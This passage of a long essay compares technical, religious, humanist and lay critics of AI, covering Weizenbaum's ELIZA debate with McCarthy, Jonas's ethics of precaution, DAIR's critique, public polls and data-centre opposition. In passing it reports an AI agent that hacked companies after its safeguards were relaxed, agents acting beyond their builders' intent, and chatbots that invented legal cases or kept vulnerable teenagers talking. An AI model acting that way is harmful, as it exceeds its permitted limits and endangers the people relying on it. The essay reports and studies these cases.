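Olah's public statements are compatible with the encyclical. A state "functionally mirrors" fear if it affects a network's behaviour as fear affects ours, for example by making the network avoid something. Leo claims that a network feels nothing from within. A network could have such a state without feeling anything, and no known measurement would settle whether it does feel something.

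Olah and Leo disagree about how sure anyone can be that AI systems feel nothing. Olah could ask how Leo can know this when he admits in paragraph 98 that the systems' inner workings are unknown. Leo would have to answer that his denial depends on a view of what feeling and understanding require, including a body and a life among other people, and not on examining those workings. That view gives anyone who shares it good reason to be confident, but others will think Leo has assumed what he needed to prove.

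### Whether such reasons bind anyone else

The main secular objection to religious arguments is that only believers have reason to accept their premises. A citizen who does not believe that God made human beings in his image, for example, has no reason to accept a law based on that belief. The American philosopher John Rawls argued that when a state makes fundamental rules for people of many faiths and none, it should be able to justify them with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Otherwise believers would be imposing their faith by force, a complaint that critics made about religious limits on embryo research.

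One reply is that believers are entitled to speak even if nobody has to agree with them. When readers told the ERLC, the Southern Baptist body behind the 2019 statement, that its theology was too narrow, it answered that this was deliberate, because it wanted to add one perspective to a conversation among people "of all faiths and no faith at all". Olah's invitation to the Church rests on the same idea. The reply defends believers' right to take part, but does not give an unbeliever a reason to agree.

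Catholics have a more ambitious reply, because their natural law tradition holds that people can discover basic moral truths by reason, without revelation. On this view, the Bible may have taught many people that everyone has equal worth, but they do not need it to see this. Believers can add that secular people also rely on premises they cannot prove, including equal human worth. Many of the campaigners who ended the British slave trade argued from the Bible, and few people now think this made their conclusion unfit for law.

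How well this reply works depends on the objection. Some people defend human control of weapons, protection for the poor and limits on private power without mentioning God, so a government can adopt these policies without taking a side on religion. The reply works less well against the objection that AI invites idolatry. A state can warn people that a chatbot makes mistakes, but if one became perfectly reliable, only someone who already believes in God could explain why it would be wrong to worship it.

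## Humanist critics

Humanist critics start from human judgement, freedom, work and culture, and ask how AI may affect these even if people never lose control of it. They try not to rely on premises that only religious believers accept.

The humanists' reasons differ from worries about accidents. An AI that did what its owner asked, caused no accidents and never resisted correction would meet their objections only in part, and some of them not at all.

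### The program that played a therapist

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the chatbot ELIZA at MIT in the mid-1960s. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can keep a conversation going without knowing much about the world. The program searched each sentence for keywords and picked the one its script ranked highest. It then replaced "my" with "your" and "me" with "you", and fitted the remaining words into a ready-made reply. In an exchange reprinted in The Guardian's *'A certain danger lurks there'* (2023), a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, and the program, which had no information about boyfriends, replied "Your boyfriend made you come here".

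The University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum* lists three reactions to ELIZA that shocked Weizenbaum, who wrote the program. People wanted to talk to it in private, therapists suggested automating therapy, and some people believed it had solved the problem of understanding language. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him write ELIZA, asked him to leave the room while she used it. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby thought a computer might treat several hundred patients an hour.

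### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum responded with *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). According to SSRC's summary, the book distinguishes deciding, a calculation that someone could eventually program, from choosing, which takes judgement and draws on emotion as well as numbers. For example, a program can decide which of two nursing homes is better once someone has settled how much price, distance and staffing count, but a daughter has to choose whether to send her father to one at all.

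The Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan set out the book's argument in three steps (Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*):

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because nobody can put all of human experience into language.
3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy with them.

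Buchanan thought the first step too simple, since people sometimes want others to treat them as anonymous, as when they vote.

In *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976), Weizenbaum quoted his own book to show that he saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer might attain. But he argued that a computer would learn about the world so differently from a human child that its intelligence would remain alien to some human affairs.

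He also objected for a reason that doesn't depend on what computers can understand. He feared that a patient treated by a machine would come to see himself as a mere object, and that this view of human beings would spread and do great harm to the culture. He compared this to the experience of many surgeons, who come to see everyone, including themselves, as objects after years of cutting and sewing. He added that surgeons once "cured" some mental disorders by prefrontal lobotomy, so a treatment isn't acceptable just because it cures patients.

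### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, was the most hostile reviewer of Weizenbaum's book. In a draft review, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them. He thought Weizenbaum's dislike of analysing living things as interacting parts, taken literally, would rule out medicine and experimental biology. The published version, *An Unreasonable Book*, warned that moralising which is "both vehement and vague" invites authoritarian abuse. Weizenbaum objected to the draft's suggestion that his politics came from the new left, and he and McCarthy argued by email that April.

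McCarthy's best points are in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). He doubted that different experience makes understanding impossible, because people who are deaf and blind develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. He also rejected the example of lobotomy, writing that if it destroys essential parts of a personality, it does not cure people. He asked whether it could be immoral to try to write a program that gives psychiatric treatment if researchers tested it for efficacy and side effects like any other treatment. He thought it was too early to attempt one, but Weizenbaum had called such work obscene, and McCarthy asked how a poor graduate student could be sure of not being guilty of obscenity.

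Benjamin Kuipers (1976) of MIT's AI laboratory restated the book's good points more calmly in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*. He agreed that an enormous cultural gulf would separate people from an intelligent computer, and that this would make the computer unsuitable as a psychiatrist or a judge. But he considered this a technical judgement, not a moral one. He also insisted that a human being is responsible for anything a machine does until somebody knows what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility.

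### Which points survive

Progress in AI has weakened the claim about alien intelligence more than the other claims. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they share far more of our culture than people expected of a computer in 1976. They still have no childhood or body, and McCarthy's example of deaf and blind people doesn't quite cover this, since they have both. Whether the difference matters depends on the task, and for many tasks it evidently doesn't.

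Researchers have also begun to run the kind of test McCarthy wanted. In 2025 a team at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial in which people with depression or anxiety who used an AI therapy chatbot improved more than people who were waiting for it. This is evidence of benefit, though a waiting list is a weak comparison. The trial barely tests Weizenbaum's fear about self-image, because a study lasting weeks can't detect a change in what a whole society thinks people are. Weizenbaum did not explain how anyone could detect such a change, and McCarthy criticised him for this vagueness.

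McCarthy was too relaxed about misplaced trust in AI. In *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986), he wrote that he had not heard of anyone placing excessive trust in an expert system, the leading kind of AI program at the time, and that any such error would be "rudely corrected". In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, yet other lawyers went on making the same mistake. Correction also depends on somebody noticing the error. A judge can look up a case, but a lonely person who takes bad advice from a chatbot may never find out that it was bad. *The Limits of Computation*, which examines ChatGPT in light of ELIZA, suggests that OpenAI probably chose the chatbot format for its ability to create personas. If so, the company used the reaction that disturbed Weizenbaum as a selling point.

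Buchanan's remedy has become harder to apply. He wanted programs that could show their reasoning on request, and managers who understood the basis for a program's decisions and were willing to override them. In 1976, developers could at least print out the rules. A modern model readily generates an explanation, but because the network is opaque, nobody can be sure the explanation describes what the network did.

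Making AI safe and obedient would not resolve Weizenbaum's main objection. Even if a machine sentenced criminals more consistently than any judge and never exceeded its instructions, he would still say that a person should do the sentencing, because it calls for respect and understanding between people. A defendant who expects a lighter or fairer sentence from the machine has a good reason to reject this view, but an argument that machines sentence well does not refute it.

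### Skill and authorship

To override a machine, people need the skill to recognise its mistakes, and they keep that skill by using it. Critics call the loss of skill through automation "deskilling". Doctors at four Polish centres reported evidence of it in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, after the centres had introduced an AI system that points out growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before the system was introduced to 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, but the doctors were experienced and the drop took only months.

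People have lost many skills without regret. Few sailors now need to navigate by the stars, and hardly anyone misses extracting square roots by hand. Losing a skill matters if people must step in when the machine fails, or if using the skill is part of what makes a life or a job worthwhile. A perfectly reliable AI would remove the need to step in, but it would also make people more likely to lose skills of the second kind, since enjoyment would be their only reason to practise. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas saw this pattern in technology generally, writing that the expansion of man's power brings "a contraction of his self-conception and being" (Jonas, 1972, in *Technology and Responsibility*).

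Weizenbaum's distinction also applies to writing that people do for its own sake. The writer Ted Chiang argued in *The New Yorker* in 2024 that art comes from making many choices. By his rough count, a 10,000-word story contains about 10,000 choices, while someone who types a 100-word prompt has made about 100. The program has to fill in the rest, largely with something like the average of what other writers chose.

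An experiment at the MIT Media Lab in 2025 gives the argument some support. Of 18 people who wrote an essay with ChatGPT, 15 could not correctly quote a sentence from it soon afterwards, compared with 2 of the 18 who wrote unaided. But the groups were small, and in later sessions, when participants could expect the question, most could quote correctly. Chiang's count of choices also needs care, because a film director can be the author of a film by choosing, rejecting and revising, without building the sets or playing the parts. A writer who works through fifty drafts with a machine may also make thousands of choices. If the writer makes only a hundred, the machine's obedience doesn't help, because the writer gave no instructions about the rest.

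### Duties to people not yet born

Jonas argued that older ethics could not deal with modern technology. Its rules, such as loving one's neighbour, concern people who live at the same time and can affect one another. They assume that an act's effects are close by, so a decent person needs no science to know what is right. The effects of modern technology reach distant places and future generations, and many are irreversible. They also accumulate, so each generation faces conditions for which past experience is little use. Jonas concluded that power over future people creates a duty to them, and therefore a duty to know what our actions will do. But our ability to predict lags behind our ability to act, and he thought that admitting this ignorance was part of the duty.

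In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, Hans Jonas argued that people have a duty to act so that the effects "are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". When forecasts differ, he thought people should heed the ones that warn of catastrophe, a rule he called the heuristics of fear, as Bertrand Guillaume (2019) explains in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*. Jonas reasoned that people may gamble only with what is theirs, and the existence of humanity does not belong to any one generation.

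The rule differs sharply from ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. Suppose a technology has a probability p of ending humanity, at a cost L, and otherwise brings a gain G. Someone who goes by averages accepts it when

(1 − p) × G > p × L, or p < G/(G + L).

If the loss is a thousand times the gain, the technology is acceptable as long as the probability of the loss is below about 0.1 percent. Jonas in effect treats the loss as infinite, so no gain can justify any chance of it.

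### Would Jonas have stopped useful research?

Nobody can prove that p is exactly zero, so the rule, taken literally, would forbid almost everything. Weizenbaum wanted scientists to renounce projects with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". Buchanan made the same objection, replying that work on energy, communication, transport and almost anything else worth applying in the next century would have unforeseeable side effects.

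Recombinant DNA research is a good test, because Weizenbaum attacked it in a letter to *Science* in July 1976. Nobody could yet rule out the feared harm, so Jonas's rule seems to favour stopping the research. But by 1982 patients with diabetes could inject human insulin made by engineered bacteria, which a permanent ban would have prevented.

Jonas has a partial defence. His rule concerns threats to humanity's existence or essential nature, so the dangers of cars or new drugs can still be weighed in the usual way. It could also allow research to resume once evidence had ruled out the gloomy forecast, which is roughly what happened after Asilomar. But someone must then judge when a forecast has become too implausible to count, and that requires the probabilities the rule was meant to replace. Giving up a technology can also have a gloomy forecast, since it might leave people defenceless against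 a plague. Sunstein makes this objection to the strong precautionary principle.

Jonas also held that a prophet of doom speaks to prevent the doom. In a passage quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, he called it "the height of injustice" to mock alarmists later because things turned out well. His objection is fair when people acted on the warning, as governments did when they restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but not when people ignored the warning and the harm still did not occur.

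His premises may be no easier to accept than a believer's. He wanted to base his ethics on reason rather than religion, by showing that nature has purposes and that life is good in itself. Guillaume thinks the attempt did not really succeed, and finds religious thinking throughout his account of life. Someone who cares about future people can accept the duty without accepting those premises.

A safe AI would remove Jonas's fear of extinction but not his whole objection. The word "genuine" in his command implies that survival is not enough. Obedient machines would also give people more power than they have ever had, and Jonas argues that more power brings more responsibility for the distant effects of using it.

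### Harm that has already begun

Other humanist critics think that attention to distant catastrophes is part of the problem. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues criticised the rush to build ever larger language models. They called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. They argued that text gathered from the web over-represents dominant viewpoints and carries biases that can harm marginalised people. Developers who collect more text than they can document incur what they call "documentation debt". They recommended weighing the environmental impact and financial cost first, choosing and documenting data carefully, and exploring research that did not depend on size. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute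 over the paper.

Gebru and her co-authors answered the March 2023 pause letter through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which she had founded. DAIR (2023) agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media, but called the rest fearmongering and hype. It named three harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the rapid spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

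DAIR's central argument was that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." It said that talk of "powerful digital minds" encourages people to trust the machines too much and makes harm look like something the machines do. It therefore wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for what their products generate. It also wanted the people most affected, including gig workers, artists and the workers who filter disturbing outputs, to have a say.

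The description of the machines as parrots no longer fits systems that prove famous theorems and break into hardened networks, whether or not they grasp meaning. The point about responsibility still holds. A headline that an AI agent hacked several companies leaves out that OpenAI built the agent, relaxed its safeguards and ran the test. But a warning about future machines can still name the companies responsible, as Coxon did with OpenAI and Anthropic. Knowing whom to blame also doesn't explain why an agent did something its builders never intended, and blame comes too late if the harm is irreversible.

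Most of DAIR's complaints would still apply to a safe and obedient AI, because they concern who controls it. Such a system might stop producing biased or false text, but it could still have been trained on work taken without permission, and an employer could use it to monitor everything its staff do.

### Whether the two concerns compete

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harm in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. All participants then rated the different risks.

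The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which people rated as more likely whatever they had read. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The correction matters because, with 69 hypotheses, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5 percent test by chance. The effect did not recur in the third, larger experiment.

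These experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading a few headlines. A parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings, so it may find it harder than a person does to attend to two risks at once. There is less evidence about institutions, and it is mixed. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with catastrophic dangers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, however, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR itself $1.1 million in August 2023, five months after the pause letter, though nobody can know what it would have given without the letter.

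Campaigners against AI catastrophe may need to raise the humanist critics' concerns to win lasting public support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and find that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health increase concern.

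## Lay critics

Lay critics of AI have no professional stake in AI research or in religious or scholarly criticism of it. They include truck drivers, parents, pensioners and programmers who build other kinds of software. Some have a personal stake, because they could lose their jobs to AI or have to live with noise from data centers. Much of the evidence about their views comes from polls, which also include people who like AI.

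### More negative than the experts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares two Pew Research Center surveys, one of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and one of 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 conferences, some of which were on business, policy or ethics, so not all the experts were technical researchers.

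| Share who | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| Are highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Are highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Are highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
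| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 55% | 57% |

The public and the experts disagree most about who will benefit and hardly at all about false information, bias or the wish for control. The public isn't gloomier about everything, since only 33 percent expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62 percent of the experts. Among the experts, 63 percent of the men but only 36 percent of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country.

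*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) found a similar gap in a smaller survey from 2025. After filtering, the sample included 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI) and 212 members of the public. Participants came from university email lists, Reddit and other social media. Most were European and all had chosen to take part, so the percentages don't represent any country's population. Of the public, 83 percent thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46 percent of practitioners. For the longer term, the share was lower among the public, at 77 percent, but slightly higher among practitioners, at 51 percent.

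Loakman and Lin also asked whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available data, such as social media posts and videos, "without explicit informed consent". Ninety percent of the public and 64 percent of practitioners were against it, while 4 percent of the public and 31 percent of practitioners were in favour. Practitioners may benefit from free data in their work, while members of the public supply the data and may have to compete with the models trained on it.

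People in other countries may be less hostile. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 77 percent were enthusiastic about the benefits of chatbots and 70 percent were worried about the risks, so at least 47 percent were both. The difference may come from the wording of the question, since "chatbots" suggests a tool people choose to use, whereas "AI" may also suggest lay-offs and data centres.

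### Polls after the September warnings

American opinion had turned against AI before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a March Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults, in which 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. On 30 September, after the warnings, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) put the figure at 53 percent. The warnings therefore seem to have had little effect on this general judgement.

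Three polls that autumn asked about human survival. The research firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults for Politico (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos questioned 2,545 (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Quinnipiac conducted the third poll.

| Poll | Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 63% saw at least a moderate risk, including 17% who thought it almost certain |
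| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% were very or somewhat concerned |
| ABC, *Post* and Ipsos | 9–13 October | Is there a high risk of human extinction from AI? | 33% said yes |

The fall from 73 to 33 percent in about two weeks doesn't show that people became less worried, because someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but possible could truthfully say both that they are somewhat concerned and that the risk is not high. Many researchers who put the risk at 5 or 10 percent might answer the same way.

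Extinction was also the risk that the fewest people in the October poll rated as high. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73 percent), many jobs being lost (65 percent), people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62 percent) and inequality growing (54 percent). In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own.

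CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults. Most wanted to slow AI development, but few wanted to end it for good, partly because respondents hoped for medical discoveries and thought the US had to compete with China.

### Gloomier about AI, but expecting fewer disasters

On the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the public thought a major AI-caused disaster by 2050 was much less likely than the experts did (35 percent versus 62 percent). This suggests that the public doesn't simply fear AI more than experts do, since it would then also expect more disasters.

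Part of the explanation is that people can dislike AI without expecting a disaster. AI could put a cashier out of work and make her son lonelier without causing any event that the panel would count. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Most of the public also fears hacking, but people who don't work with these systems may not realise how much damage an attack could do.

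People's attitudes to AI can also depend on how much they expect to benefit from it. Suppose AI improves a programmer's life by 20 points on some scale and worsens a cashier's by 3, and a disaster would take 5 points from each of them. The programmer thinks a disaster 62 percent likely and still expects to gain 20 − 0.62 × 5 = 16.9 points. The cashier thinks it 35 percent likely and expects to lose 3 + 0.35 × 5 = 4.75 points. She has good reason to be more hostile to AI even though she thinks a disaster is less likely.

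Self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, however, because many people apparently worry about the risk to others. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 40 percent of Americans called generative AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 23 percent called it that risky for themselves.

Distrust helps explain the hostility but not the lower forecast. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who distrust a company will doubt the benefits it promises, but they should also doubt its assurances of safety and so expect more disasters. The forecast also comes from a single question, and ordinary people rarely have to put a number on such risks.

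### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, shows how quickly such numbers can change. It studies an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, a physicist, then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

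About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 left them unchanged.

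Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. After little more than an hour, the newcomers had also gained the most confidence in their answers.

Hearing more about AI made the newcomers more afraid, which counts against the idea that people fear it only because nobody has explained it to them. But they had heard the case mainly from a committed advocate, who also co-wrote the study, and a talk by Yann LeCun might have had the opposite effect. The audience had chosen to attend, some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

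### Neighbours, workers and parents

Lay opposition has organised most visibly against data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* that 90 percent of public comments at hundreds of local government meetings opposed new data centres. Angry people are more likely to speak at meetings, but the October poll also found that 72 percent of Americans, including 58 percent of Republicans, opposed a new data centre in their own community.

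Opponents of data centers mostly give practical reasons that don't depend on what the computers are used for. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72 percent of opponents cited electricity costs and 64 percent cited water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). WTOP News' *Data center concerns flare at Prince William County town hall* (2026) describes residents of the Virginia county complaining of a constant hum, rising bills and tax breaks for the industry.

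Others objected that nobody had consulted them. In Bow, New Hampshire, residents learned in August 2026 that officials and a utility had discussed a data centre for the site of a closed coal plant. "We know nothing," one resident told a public meeting in September (NEPM, *It was a revenue-generating power plant*, 2026). Mark Mansfield, a third-generation landowner in Lee County, North Carolina, had never spoken at a public meeting before he told his county commissioners that voters would remove them (Townes, *I've Had Enough*, 2026).

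Workers have organised to protect their jobs. The Teamsters, a union that represents many American truck drivers, has campaigned for state laws requiring a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried mainly about losing his own job and could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night (WHDH's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

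Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for almost five months in 2023, partly over AI. They were defending both their income and their say in how their work is made. They won a rule that studios cannot require them to use AI, though writers may choose to use it with the studio's consent.

In September 2025, parents whose teenagers had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots testified before a US Senate subcommittee. They argued that chatbot companies had designed their products to keep children talking and had failed to protect them. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she uses AI to prepare lessons but wants the government to protect children and privacy.

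### Ignorance and *The Terminator*

Polls suggest that films are not the main source of lay fear of AI, although critics often dismiss the fear as something people pick up from them. If films were the main source, one would expect people to worry most about machines that act on their own, but more Americans worry about people who misuse AI, and more see a high risk of lost jobs than of extinction. Theusch did mention *The Terminator*, in which machines try to wipe out humanity, but only after describing the trucks. The polls don't rule out that films make extinction easier to imagine.

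Lack of experience is not a convincing explanation either. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent of American adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024. Opinion became more negative over roughly the same period. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make a final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. Loakman and Lin found no significant difference between members of the public who worked in other areas of technology and those who didn't, though a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 212.

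Using a chatbot doesn't teach anyone how developers train it, and some lay beliefs go beyond the evidence. The 17 percent who told Politico's pollsters that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity were more confident than most worried researchers. A family also cannot tell from its electricity bill how much of an increase comes from data centres rather than fuel prices or a cold winter.

### What people count as a risk

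Psychologists have long studied why the public and experts disagree about risk. In the late 1970s, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and their colleagues asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first, while risk experts ranked it twentieth. Yet the same lay people estimated that nuclear power caused fewer deaths in an ordinary year than anything else on the list.

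The experts' rankings closely followed the expected number of deaths. Lay people also considered whether those exposed had chosen the risk and could control it, whether it was unfamiliar, and whether a single accident might kill many people. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr had estimated that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones imposed on them. Later researchers disputed the figure but confirmed that people care about more than the death toll.

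Few people chose to have their writing used to train AI or a data centre built near their homes. This could help to explain why the public expects fewer disasters from AI than technical researchers do, but disapproves of it more. The experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* considered the public among the groups most vulnerable to AI's risks, but thought developers and governments had the main responsibility for reducing them.

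Cass Sunstein, reviewing Slovic's work in 2002, trusted lay judgement less. He argued that experts usually disagree with the public because they know more of the facts. Fear of nuclear power supports his point, because it probably kept coal plants running, and coal smoke kills far more people than nuclear power does. Lay fear is also poor evidence of how likely an AI catastrophe is. But knowing more facts would not settle a complaint about consent or fairness. Even if the residents of Bow knew exactly how loud a data centre would be, they could still object that others would get most of the benefit.

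Some of these complaints would be easier to satisfy than others. In Vineland, New Jersey, the head of a data-centre company promised that residents' electricity bills would not soar and offered weekly fresh food for poor families. One man thought people should give the executive a chance, but Yuleza Negron said, "We don't know this guy from a can of paint" (CBS News' *At town hall on proposed data center in South Jersey*). An enforceable contract might reassure her, but it would probably not satisfy Kevin and Anne McManus of Bow, whose taxes have climbed for years and who told NEPM that they would not accept a data centre in exchange for lower ones.

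## Where the reasons agree and where they differ

People may support the same law for different reasons. A parent may want to protect children from chatbots, a bishop may want a person to be responsible for every serious decision, and an engineer may want better tests. They might disagree once a company met one of these demands but ignored the others. The table lists each group's typical reasons.

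| | Technical researchers | Religious critics | Humanist critics | Lay critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do they fear losing? | Lives, and people's ability to correct their machines | Human dignity, conscience, and relationships with God and other people | Judgement, skill, authorship, and a future for people not yet born | Jobs, children's safety, affordable bills, a say in decisions |
| How would AI cause the loss? | Wrong objectives, untested systems, misuse, races between companies | People treat others as material, or hand moral decisions to machines | Machines take over tasks that call for human respect or practice, and builders escape blame | Companies impose AI on people who gain little from it |
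| Does probability matter? | Usually | For objections to consequences, but not for objections in principle | Not to Jonas when humanity is at stake | Yes, but so do consent and fairness |
| What evidence would change their minds? | Proof before use that a system stays within safe limits | For some objections, none about the machine | Evidence that people keep their skills and self-respect, though some objections would remain | Secure incomes, enforceable promises |
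| What remedy do they want? | Better tests, outside evaluators, slower development | Human responsibility, limits on private power, a ban on some uses | Some tasks reserved for people, and builders who answer for harm | Regulation, union contracts, local consent |

People in the same column often disagree widely. Evan Hubinger fears the machines themselves, while Yann LeCun is more afraid of the companies that own them. Bengio, who will not accept even a 1 percent chance of extinction, is closer to Jonas than to colleagues who weigh harms against benefits. Swiss church leaders hold that technology is never neutral, but Roy Moran, who founds churches, calls AI just a tool. DAIR wants to hold companies responsible for harm to people alive today, whereas Jonas wrote about people who do not yet exist. Some residents might accept a data centre in return for a good contract, and others would refuse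 one on any terms. A few people, such as Weizenbaum, a programmer with humanist reasons, belong in two columns.

Three imaginary cases show how far the reasons diverge.

### A controllable superintelligence that does all the work

Technical researchers would be divided over a superintelligence that always obeyed its owner, accepted correction and did every job better and more cheaply than people. Anyone who feared only a loss of control should be satisfied, but researchers who fear concentrated power would be more alarmed than before, because the owner would no longer need workers, soldiers or officials.

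For many lay critics, the answer would depend on who got the money. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* cites a model by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages come to depend on what it costs to do the same work by computer, and labour's share of total income approaches zero. Total income could still be enormous, so a government that taxed the machines' owners could pay everyone well. A truck driver worried about the rent might accept that, but Hollywood's screenwriters might not, because they went on strike for a say in their work as well as for their pay.

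Religious critics could disagree about whether work is a calling or a burden. In Genesis, God puts Adam in the garden to tend it, and painful toil comes later, as a punishment. A believer could welcome machines that ended drudgery but still object if people no longer had anything useful to do for one another. Weizenbaum would not want a machine to act as a judge or a therapist, however well it performed. Other humanists might welcome the added leisure, since people could still paint, garden and prove theorems for pleasure.

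### A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone

Now suppose a system would cure most diseases but had a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, the average loss is

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 lives.

Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so someone who counts only people now living should accept the system even if all it did was end cancer. The median answer in Katja Grace's latest survey of AI researchers was 10 percent, a hundred times this system's 0.1 percent risk, so many of them would consider it unusually safe.

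Other researchers would doubt the number, for the reason Ord and colleagues gave about the collider. They might also point out that a hundred such systems would carry a total risk of about 9.5 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰).

Jonas would refuse any gamble with humanity's existence, because he thought no generation had the right to take one. Someone who weighs costs and benefits might also refuse, after counting the people who would never be born if humanity died out.

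Religious critics have no common rule for such a gamble. The Catholic principle of double effect allows a good act with a bad side effect if the person does not intend the harm, does not use it as a means, and has a serious enough reason to risk it. For example, it allows a surgeon to attempt a dangerous operation to save a patient. Catholics applying the principle to AI would have to weigh the benefits against the risk, much as an engineer does, and two Catholics could reach opposite conclusions.

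Lay critics might ask who had chosen the risk from the AI system, since nobody could opt out of it. About 40,000 of some 340 million Americans die on the roads each year, so the average American has a one in a thousand chance of dying that way every eight or nine years. Most people accept this risk, but they usually choose to travel, and a crash leaves nearly everyone else alive.

### A companion that leaves its users happy and alone

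A companion program could have adult users who are happy but gradually stop seeing other people. Suppose it never lies to them, reveals their secrets or encourages them to hurt themselves. People who agree about everything the program does could still disagree about whether a happy, solitary life is a harm, so more tests would not settle whether to allow it.

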